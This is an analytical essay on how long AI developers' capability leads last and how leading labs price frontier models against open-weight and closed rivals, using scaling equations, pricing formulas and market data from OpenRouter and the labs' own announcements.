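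When DeepSeek developed R1, it trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error and another by distillation, using R1's outputs. The first copy solved 47% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the second solved 73%. This shows that distillation can be much more effective than trial and error for a model of that size, but not how much distillation from closed American models helped the large Chinese models.

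Lambert thinks distillation explains a large part of the catching up, because the best open-model developers constantly distil the strongest closed models. He expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, takes up more of post-training. This is informed opinion, and the regression by Mertens and colleagues can't settle the matter either, since they count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's own efficiency.

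Distillation is also limited by timing, because a rival can't start until it has access to the teacher model. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks only five months after Claude Mythos Preview could, even though only selected security teams had access to Mythos Preview. Zhipu may have learned something from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had put on general sale in June, but it had little time to do that. This suggests that rivals can catch up quickly even when they can't query the first model to have a capability.

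### The diminishing-returns argument

Gundlach and colleagues argue that even a developer that increases its spending far faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage. They call a model trained on a small fixed budget a "meek" model. Their starting point is a scaling relation, an equation that other researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

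L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. C is effective computing, counted in arithmetic operations. More computing cannot reduce the loss below 1.7. Because the exponent is small, a developer that uses ten times as much computing removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

Suppose first that a leader always has ten times its follower's budget. A follower that spends $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations in the paper's example, has 0.85 of removable loss left. The leader's extra spending eliminates about 30% of that, giving it an advantage of about 0.26. But improvements in chips and algorithms that reach both developers halve the follower's removable loss every 3.3 years. The leader's extra spending still eliminates 30% of what remains, so its advantage falls to 0.13 after 3.3 years and 0.03 after ten.

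The version in the paper is more favourable to the leader. Both developers start with $1,000. The follower never spends more, while the leader raises its budget 3.57-fold every year. Their equation gives these results:

| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

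The difference peaks after about three years and then shrinks, even though by the tenth year the leader is spending 336,000 times as much. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of the scaling relation, the peak comes after about ten years.

In this argument the gap shrinks when measured in points but grows when measured in months. After ten years the follower reaches the loss that the leader reached after 5.2 years, so it is nearly five years behind and falling further back. Actual open-weight developers are a few months behind, and their lag has been steady or shrinking. They are not "meek" in the paper's sense, because they increase their own budgets and copy the leaders. The argument is more relevant to a university or a small company that will never do so.

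The result also holds only if the follower receives the improvements in chips and algorithms, and if models keep learning from a fixed body of human text, which they can only approach more and more closely. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether it holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or AI-generated data, since such models can acquire skills that are not in the text. Both methods are now central to how labs train their best models. Competitive settings are another exception, because a slightly better player may win most games.

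Their data give mixed support. Models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best available on MMLU-Pro. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

### Small errors and long tasks

The main objection is that a small difference in error rate can decide whether a long task succeeds. In a job of 100 steps where one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99^100, or about 37%, of such jobs. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 13%, so the better model finishes nearly three times as many.

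The difference persists as both models improve. At 99.9% and 99.8% per step, they complete 90% and 82% of 100-step jobs, which looks like convergence. But on 1,000-step jobs, they complete 37% and 14%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues explain in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that the longest job a model can complete with a given probability is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. The better model in this example has half the error rate both before and after the improvement, so it can handle jobs about twice as long. The longest jobs the two models have even odds of completing are 69 and 34 steps before the improvement, and 693 and 346 steps after it.

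Fogelson and co-authors, including all three who wrote the original paper, revise its conclusion. They prove that the gap must eventually close on any measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score, provided the follower's effective computing keeps growing exponentially. On a measure with no ceiling, such as task length, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by only about 0.7 when the amount of computing is squared.

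The paper illustrates this with METR's data on time horizons. It assumes that a leader and a follower had equal computing power when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and that only the leader has increased its spending since. Under the paper's assumptions, the leader would have a 75% chance of completing a one-hour task by March 2026, and the follower a 42% chance. By 2033 both would succeed more than 97% of the time. But over the same seven years, the longest task the leader can complete in half its attempts would go from five times as long as the follower's to more than 200 times as long. In 2033 the leader's task would take a person about seven working years, and the follower's less than two weeks. The paper presents these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts, but they show that the same trend can look like catching up when measured by success on a fixed task and like a growing lead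 when measured by the length of tasks each can complete.

Which measure matters depends on the customer. In the paper's example, a software engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours cares about its accuracy over that interval, and will eventually see little difference between expensive and cheap models. But an engineer who wants to hand over longer and longer projects will continue to see a difference between them.

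The step-by-step calculation leaves out an agent's ability to notice and correct its own mistakes. If both models in the first example corrected nine in ten of their mistakes, they would complete 90% and 82% of 100-step jobs. Customers would then notice the difference mainly on longer jobs. If the better model also corrected a larger share of its mistakes, the gap would be wider.

The link to computing is even weaker. Under the scaling relation that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error rate, and so doubling the length of task a model can handle, takes about 90 times as much training compute. Even with effective compute growing fourteenfold a year, that would take a leader about 20 months. But the time horizons of closed models have doubled roughly every five or six months. Training on long tasks, which the scaling relation leaves out, probably accounts for much of the difference.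 The objection therefore shows that a small lead in accuracy can be valuable, but not that the developer with the most compute will keep it.

### Computing scale

Computing has the best statistical support as a source of advantage at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to the computing used in training. The computing used to train the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithmic progress. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to computing than its rivals have.

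The study also found differences in skill. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its computing as a typical small developer, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. But these advantages mattered mostly for smaller models, and a single company could train two models that differed more than fortyfold in efficiency, which suggests that it had no dependable method for training efficient models.

The study is limited by data that end in March 2025 and by estimates of computing power that largely miss reinforcement learning, because they are based on a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Returns diminish as scores approach a test's maximum. By the regression's estimate, ten times the computing power would raise a model scoring 50% on MMLU-Pro to 69%, but a model scoring 90% only to 95%.

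A computing advantage lasts only while the leader keeps paying for it. In the earlier example, a leader with ten times its rival's budget stays ten and a half months ahead as long as it maintains that ratio. If it stops increasing its spending and the rival doesn't, the lead disappears. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Fogelson and colleagues point out that spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it.

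### Data from use

A lab with many customers can see where its models fail, which answers people correct and which kinds of work they try to hand over. In principle this advantage compounds, because a better product attracts more users, whose data improve it further. Open-weight developers get less of this data, since their models are largely used on other companies' servers. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March 2026. The developers of the models it hosts don't automatically see any of that traffic.

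There is little evidence that user data gives labs a large advantage. Lambert lists it, along with research computing and purchased data, among the resources that have given the top labs only "relatively fine margins". Contracts with business customers often forbid labs from training on the customers' data, and records of a model's failures go out of date once a new model stops making the same mistakes.

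Information about what to work on may be more valuable. Lambert thinks the leading American labs have a better sense than others of which capabilities matter in practice. Anthropic's focus on coding agents while OpenAI and Google were competing on reasoning benchmarks fits that view. But rivals could see what Anthropic was selling, and they built coding agents too.

### Secrecy

Anthropic evidently believes it has secrets that would help its rivals. Staff from METR spent eleven weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

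The growth rates from the diminishing-returns argument allow a rough estimate of how long a lead such secrets can provide. Suppose a leader and a rival have equal budgets, but each improvement in the leader's algorithms takes a year to reach the rival. The rival then has 2.8 times less effective computing than the leader. Because the rival's total effective computing grows fourteenfold a year, it makes up that deficit in just under five months. A year of secrecy therefore keeps the leader about five months ahead, but only as long as it keeps finding new secrets.

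A lead would keep growing only if some improvements never got out, and Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever". Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could slow followers considerably, but they think the gap would still eventually close on measures with a ceiling, as long as some progress remained shared.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If a lab's models help it build better models, which then help even more, a small lead could grow. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that AI is already speeding up the company's work.

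The tools are improving quickly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Performance was also very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

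These measures cover how much agents help with the work, and OpenAI's researchers had mixed views on how much that help contributed to their models. They complained about the agents' research judgment. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents.

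METR tried to measure the effect on the models themselves. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

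The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR had no comparison group, and its evidence mainly concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to automate than open-ended research.

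Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The low February figure fits METR's view, which Lorica reports, that other factors probably played a larger part in the acceleration of late 2025.

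Anthropic has built its strategy around such gains. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also warns in its October prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. The warning suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect its present models, brand or customer base to protect it for long. It is not a forecast, though, because companies use a prospectus to disclose anything that might go wrong.

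### When faster research would widen a lead

A lab's lead grows only if AI speeds up its research more than it speeds up its rivals'. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and count one unit of capability as a month's progress at the old pace. After a year, the possibilities look like this:

| Change in pace | Capability gap | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 6 units | 6 months |
| Both double their pace | 6 units | 3 months |
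| Leader doubles, rival speeds up by half | 12 units | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles | 18 units | 9 months |

If every lab doubles its pace, a six-month lead shrinks to three months, because rivals cover the same distance in half the time. If the leader doubles its pace and its rival speeds up by half, the capability gap doubles in the first year, but the lead time is still six months at the end of that year. By the end of the second year, it would be nine months.

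Rivals have access to many of the same tools, including open-weight models and publicly available closed models, which are usually only months behind those a leading lab uses internally. But a few months may matter. If the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose steadily from March to October, agents from four months earlier would complete about a third of the tasks instead of nearly half.

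Access to computing may also widen the gap between labs. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000 worth. A lab that runs its own model pays only for the computing, while a rival that rents the model also pays the lab's margin. A developer short of chips would also have to choose between running more research agents, training its next model and serving customers.

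For a lead to last, the leader's gains must also not leak to rivals. If an agent discovers a better training method, employees can take it to a rival just as they could a colleague's idea. Automation might reduce this risk if fewer people understood each discovery. But to earn money from a better model, a lab has to sell access to it, and rivals can then distil it, however the lab made it. A lab could avoid that by keeping the model for its own research, but it would give up the revenue that pays for its computing.

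Lag estimates do not yet show leading labs pulling away. For instance, AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag on cyber tests shortened between 2025 and July 2026, a period in which METR thinks Anthropic was speeding up. Followers may have been catching up, but the lag would also have shortened if every developer had sped up equally and the capability gap had stayed the same.

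## How much can a developer charge for being ahead?

A developer that is ahead can charge its nearest rival's price plus whatever its model's extra successes are worth to the customer. This premium can be many times the cost of running the model when the work is valuable and the rival often gets it wrong, but it is close to zero when the work is low-value or easy. The evidence broadly supports this, but buyers have paid more for closed models than benchmark scores seem to justify, and competition between sellers of equally good models has not driven prices down to cost.

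### The ceiling on the leader's price

Suppose a customer gains v dollars when a task succeeds and nothing when it fails. The leading model succeeds with probability q1 and costs p1 per task, and the weaker one succeeds with probability q2 and costs p2. The customer's expected gain is q1v − p1 from the leader and q2v − p2 from the rival, so the leader wins the sale only if

p1 ≤ p2 + (q1 − q2)v

The frontier premium is therefore at most (q1 − q2)v, the difference in success rates multiplied by the value of a success.

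If the leader succeeds 90% of the time and a rival charging $0.50 per task succeeds 80% of the time, the leader can charge up to $5.50 for a task worth $50. For a task worth $1, it can charge only up to $0.60, even though the models and the cost of running them are the same.

The customer can also use neither model, so the leader can never charge more than q1v. If a task is worth 50 cents, the customer wouldn't use the rival's model, because 80% of 50 cents is 40 cents, which is less than the rival's price. The leader could charge at most 45 cents for that task.

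The formula assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond the fee. If each failure also does d dollars of damage, the maximum premium rises to (q1 − q2)(v + d). For a $5 task whose failures cost $15 each to put right, it rises from $1.00 to $4.00. This is one reason a bank might pay more than a hobbyist for the same improvement in reliability.

Retries, by contrast, lower the price the leader can charge. If the customer can tell at once whether an answer is right, and each attempt is independent, the customer can run the cheap model until it succeeds. At 50 cents an attempt and an 80% success rate, a success costs 62.5 cents on average. A leader with a 90% success rate then can't charge more than about 56 cents per attempt, however valuable the task is. In practice, a model that fails a hard problem once will often fail it again, and checking the answer may take a person more time than the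 model saves. But where software can check the work, as with some programming tasks, a lead in accuracy is worth less than the simple formula implies.

The premium also shrinks when both models nearly always succeed. If one model succeeds 99.9% of the time and the other 99.8%, the better model's developer can charge only 5 cents more for a $50 task. The premium can grow again on longer jobs. If those are the success rates for each step, the models complete 37% and 14% of the 1,000-step jobs in the earlier example, which supports a premium of about $230 on a job worth $1,000. A developer can therefore lose its premium on everything customers bought last year and still earn a large one on work they have just begun to delegate.

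### When a second seller catches up

If a rival matches the leader's success rate, the quality term disappears and only the rival's price is left. Economists call the result Bertrand competition. Suppose two sellers have equally good models, each costs 40 cents per task to run, and both charge $5.50. They split the customers, so each earns $2.55 for every task in the market. If one cuts its price to $5.40, it wins every customer and earns $5.00 per task. The other then has the same reason to undercut, and this continues until the price reaches 40 cents. If one of them can run its model for 30 cents, it can charge just under 40 cents and earn almost 10 cents per task.

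When the weaker rival charges only its running cost, c2, a leader with running cost c1 can earn at most (q1 − q2)v + (c2 − c1) per task. A lab can therefore profit from a better model or from cheaper computing.

The leader has to beat every rival's offer, and the tightest limit often comes from another closed lab. In the original example, the leader could charge up to $5.50 for the $50 task when its rival was an open-weight model with an 80% success rate and a price of 50 cents. Adding a second closed model with an 88% success rate and a price of $1.00 lowers that ceiling to $2.00. Since the best closed models are usually closer in capability to each other than to open-weight ones, competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may limit the price of the very best model more than open-weight models do. Open-weight models still affect the leader's price indirectly, because they limit what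 the second closed lab can charge.

A lab with no spare chips gains little from undercutting its rivals, because it can't serve the customers it would win. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, it presented the price as a temporary way to manage limited capacity, according to the trade publication Forkast. A high price can reflect a shortage of chips as well as a lead in quality, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much each contributes.

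### Customers who value quality differently

A developer that sells at a single price can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Economists call products vertically differentiated when everyone agrees which is better but some people will pay more for the improvement than others.

If the tasks customers bring to the 90% and 80% models are spread evenly in value from nothing to $50, and the leading model costs 50 cents per task to run, its developer earns the most profit by charging $3.00 per task. At that price, it wins every task worth more than $25, because the extra ten points of success are worth more on those tasks than the extra $2.50 it charges over the rival's price. The rival wins most of the rest. A higher price would lose the leader too many tasks, and a lower price would earn it too little on each.

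| What the rival offers | Leader's best price | Leader's share of tasks | Leader's profit per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success at $0.50 | $3.00 | 50% | $125 |
| 80% success at $0.05 | $2.78 | 46% | $104 |
| 85% success at $0.50 | $1.75 | 50% | $63 |
| 90% success at $0.50 | $0.50 | any | $0 |

The leader loses about a sixth of its profit if the rival cuts its price by 90%, but half if the rival closes half the quality gap without cutting its price. In this example, a leading lab should worry much more about a rival model's quality than about its price.

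Real sellers offer several products to separate the customers who will pay more from those who won't. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, work out the most profitable set of offers for a lab that knows how customers' needs vary in general but can't see any one customer's needs. Each customer has many tasks of different value, which would normally make the problem intractable. They show that under their assumptions one number is enough:

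θ = (∫ wᵢ^(1/(1−σ)) di)^(1−σ)

Here wᵢ is the value the customer places on task i, and σ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the benefit of using more tokens on a task diminishes. When σ is one half, a company with a quarter of its tasks worth 4 and the rest worth nothing has a θ of 2, as does a company whose tasks are all worth 2. The two companies would buy the same plan but spread the tokens differently.

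The slides for *The Economics of Large Language Models*, an earlier title of the same work, add competition from open models. A leading developer faces a "competitive fringe" of hosts that sell tokens at marginal cost. The fringe's model is cheaper to run but gains less from being adapted to a customer's needs. The customers then fall into three groups:

- Those with low θ use only the open model.
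- Those in the middle stay with the leader, because it sells them a bigger allowance than it otherwise would, just big enough that they have no reason to top it up with open tokens.
- Those with high θ also stay, and buy what they would have bought if the open model did not exist.

In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin advises the leader to cut its prices for mid-range users after a cheap open model arrives. For some costs and mixes of customers, one or more of the user groups is empty. The proof also assumes that the open model gains nothing from adaptation, which is unrealistic because people have been adapting open weights since LLaMA.

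Some of the labs' offers look like attempts to sort customers in this way. Anthropic sells subscriptions from $20 to $200 a month that give access to the same family of models and differ mainly in how much computing they include. Customers can also pay more to get the same answers sooner. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the normal price, and OpenAI charges 40% less on several models if the customer will wait up to eight hours.

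### The price of an old capability and the price of the newest model

The price of any fixed level of AI capability falls steeply over time, while the price of the newest model changes much less and sometimes rises.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10 with today's best model will cost about $4.25 in four months and 77 cents in a year. So a developer with a four-month lead can expect its present capability to sell for less than half of today's price by the time the lead runs out.

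Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work by Epoch that found token prices falling between tenfold and a thousandfold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another group measured the expected cost of a correct answer and found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. Estimates conflict even for GPT-4-class capability. Smolin estimates that its price fell about 90% in 16 months, or 5.6-fold a year, while Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the fall at a thousandfold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. Demirer and colleagues used the lowest price anyone charged for a model with a given score, so their figure includes savings from always switching to the cheapest seller, which few customers do.

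These price falls do not by themselves show that the labs' premiums are disappearing. The blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes three causes from the later version of this research by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Better methods allow smaller models to do the same work, better chips and software make a given model cheaper to run, and sellers compete. Only competition reduces the seller's margin. If the cost of serving a model and its price both fall tenfold, the seller keeps the same share of each dollar.

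The price of the newest model has followed a different pattern. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on 11 November 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by late September $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A request with a 10,000-token document and a 1,000-token answer cost about 2.3 cents with GPT-5 and 15 cents with Astra. The comparison exaggerates the increase somewhat, because OpenAI already sold more expensive Pro versions of its models in 2025. Anthropic's most expensive model has become cheaper over roughly the same period. Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1 in October 2025 and now charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, a cut of 47% in 13 months, which is still far smaller than a 13-fold fall.

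The average price also stays up because customers use savings to buy better models instead of paying less per token. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from one account, buyers paid about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. Over the same year, the score of the model that produced the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the Artificial Analysis index.

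### List prices and the cuts of 2026

The list prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of the same request as above, with 10,000 tokens read and 1,000 written.

| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 12 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 3 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.15 cents |
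| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 15 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 3 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.15 cents |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | 0.17 cents |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic's list after the release of Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI's list of late September. Forkast reported the DeepSeek price in July. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, and on its newer list Astra costs four times as much as Sol in the same class of service, down from five times in the GPT-6 generation.

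Forkast put Fable 5's price at 70 times that of DeepSeek V4-Flash. That is right for input tokens, but the ratio for output tokens was nearly 180. The cheapest closed models cost slightly less than V4-Flash for the request in the table. The models may not be equally capable, and DeepSeek may have changed its price since July. Still, a customer looking for a cheap model no longer has to choose an open-weight one.

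The labs cut prices most at the low end of the market. In October 2025 Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, ten times the present price of Haiku 5.5. The price of the Sonnet models fell by a third over the same period. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI lowered the prices of Luna and its mid-range model but not of its most capable one. OpenAI did cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, from $5 and $30 in July to a promotional $4 and $20 by late September, but by then GPT-6 Astra had replaced it at the top of the range. GPT-6 Sol launched at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

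This partly matches the prediction by Bergemann and colleagues. The leaders protected the price of their best models and cut prices in the middle of their range. But the theory also predicts that they will leave the lowest-value customers to the open models, and they have instead competed hardest for those customers. This may be because the theory assumes that the leader's model costs more to run than the open models. In practice, a lab can build a small, cheap model, partly by distilling its large one, and so compete with open-weight hosts on cost.

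Price cuts for the top models came later or were less visible. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it kept the base price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens but reduced other costs for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November it cut the base price by a fifth with Fable 5.2. Its charge for stored input fell much further, from $1 per million tokens for Fable 5 on its June price list to 20 cents in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That matters for agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, rereads 100,000 stored tokens at each one and writes 100,000 tokens in all. Apart from the charge for new input, the job would have cost $15 with Fable 5 and costs $6 with Fable 5.2, a drop of 60%.

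Differences in how many tokens the models use can affect the cost of a task as much as any of these cuts. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries. Counting only output costs, Astra at $50 per million tokens would be cheaper than Opus 5.5 at $20 per million on any task where it wrote less than 40% as many tokens.

Leading open-weight developers have also charged more than their reputation for low prices suggests. Mozilla's report put the price of the best open-weight model of September 2026 at 60% of the closed leader's. That fits the formula, since an open model only a few points behind does not need a 90% discount to attract customers. But when weights are free, competition among hosts should push the price down to the cost of running the model, so a discount of only 40% means either that the best open models have become expensive to run or that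 few hosts yet compete to serve them.

### When is the best model worth its price?

How much extra a developer can charge for a better model depends heavily on the work, as Anthropic's own figures show. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5. If both use the same number of tokens, a task that costs $2 with Opus costs $4 with Fable. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Fable scores 49.1% and Opus 45.5%. Dividing the extra $2 by the 3.6-percentage-point difference gives a break-even value of $56, so a customer with similar work should choose Fable only for tasks worth more than that. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, Fable scores 41.3% and Opus 21.3%, which lowers the break-even value to $10.

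On other tests the more expensive model, Fable 5.2, doesn't lead. Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo score than Fable on one test of knowledge work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Anthropic advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. The two break-even values are rough, because Anthropic reports Opus's scores at its highest effort setting but Fable's at settings labelled "Xhigh" and "High", and the models probably used different numbers of tokens.

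Opus 5.5 is therefore one of the competing models that limit what the lab can charge for Fable 5.2. The lab controls the price of Opus 5.5, the cheaper of the two. Setting it too low would draw customers away from Fable 5.2, but setting it too high may send them to Google or an open-weight host.

### What buyers pay for open and closed models

The best public evidence on actual purchases comes from OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues collected daily prices and usage from its live and archived web pages and matched them to scores on the Artificial Analysis index. They also had Microsoft Azure records of individual firms' model use between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies and app developers, and almost half of the tokens they buy are for programming. They can see every price in one place and change models easily, so OpenRouter is where AI models are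 most likely to have become a commodity.

The paper compares prices at equal capability using a regression on 152 models. The regression estimated how the price of input tokens varied with a model's score, whether its weights were open, whether it could reason through intermediate steps, how much text it could take in, how old it was and who made it. At the same score, open models were 87% cheaper, so closed models cost roughly eight times as much. Leaving out age and maker makes the difference about 91%, which the paper's summary rounds to 90%. A model one point higher on the index cost about 3.9% more, so a ten-point lead went with a price nearly 50% higher, a much smaller premium than the one for being closed.

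Closed models nevertheless kept most of the market. The paper's introduction puts the open share of tokens consistently below 30%, but its weekly figures show a rise from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and a fall back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, inexpensive closed coding model from xAI. This supports the view that open models compete at least as directly with cheap closed models as with frontier ones.

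Nagle and Yue studied the same marketplace, OpenRouter, using data from May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens at six times the price of open models, and took over 95% of the revenue. They then looked for "dominated choices", in which a buyer used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. Moving all of that use to the better open models would have cut the average price by more than 70% and saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025.

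The researchers then applied the same percentage savings to three estimates of the whole market's size: $35.1 billion from a market survey, $42.7 billion from the number of tokens Google reported, and $60.4 billion from OpenAI's estimated revenue. The resulting savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year, and the researchers' preferred estimate is $24.8 billion.

The estimate may not hold for the whole market, because OpenRouter carried just under 1% of it and its customers are unlikely to choose models the way a large bank does. The estimate also assumes fixed prices. If most customers of closed models had begun to leave, the labs would have cut prices long before the last one left, and the customers who stayed would have received some of the saving.

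Above all, buyers may be sensible to choose a closed model even when an open one costs less and scores at least as well on benchmarks. Suppose a task costs 50 cents with an open model and $3.00 with a closed one, the sixfold ratio that Nagle and Yue found. By the formula, the extra $2.50 is worth paying for a task worth $50 when done correctly if the closed model succeeds five percentage points more often. Public benchmarks can easily miss a gap of that size. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six points behind GPT-5.5 on a public coding test and 36 points behind on a private one. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and treat their estimate as a measure of what buyers implicitly pay for unobserved factors, which may include reliability, trust in the brand, reluctance to use foreign models, and switching costs. The billions they estimate are then partly waste and partly a fair price for quality that benchmarks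 don't capture, but nobody knows the proportions.

Hidden quality can't explain the whole premium. On a $1 task, five percentage points of reliability are worth 5 cents, and no plausible difference in reliability would justify paying $2.50. In theory, buyers should send such work to cheap models, and to a large extent they do. On OpenRouter in late 2025, models used for programming averaged 0.51 on the index, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Customers doing search-engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank highly) paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while translation customers paid 17 cents. Only a tenth of all tokens came from models scoring above about 0.6, although the best scored above 0.7.

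OpenRouter users paid just 16 cents per million tokens for legal work, the lowest price reported, even though legal mistakes can be very costly. Perhaps they mostly use AI to sort documents in bulk, where each document is worth little. It would be unwise to assume that a whole profession does high-value work and will buy the best model.

Use of open-weight models has grown since these studies, at least in this marketplace. Chinese models (most of the leading ones are open-weight) have handled at least 30% of the work that American companies send through OpenRouter every week since February 2026, with a peak of 46%, according to Roko's Basilisk. Their share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025. They cost 60 to 90% less than the leading American models, roughly the same discount as in 2025, so price alone doesn't explain the change. A better explanation, based on the formula, may be that the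 open models began to succeed nearly as often as the leading American ones, which made the discount worth taking.

### Customers who do not treat rivals as equals

If models were interchangeable, a successful new release would take customers from every rival. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The release of Claude 4 Sonnet in May followed the same pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, seems to have attracted new use without taking much from other models.

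This suggests models are also horizontally differentiated, meaning that customers disagree about which is best. A programmer who prefers Claude's way of working may not consider GPT-4o a close substitute, even if it scores the same and is priced lower. The main limit on the price of a new Claude may then be competition from the previous Claude. Demirer and colleagues ran no experiment, and they looked at usage only in the 20 days before and after each release, so they would have missed slower movements between companies.

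Customers did move over longer periods. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's then rose to just over 40%, and xAI took a large share from both after late August. The ten most popular models that December accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. A lead in sales was therefore as temporary as a lead in capability, and a company had to keep releasing models to hold its place.

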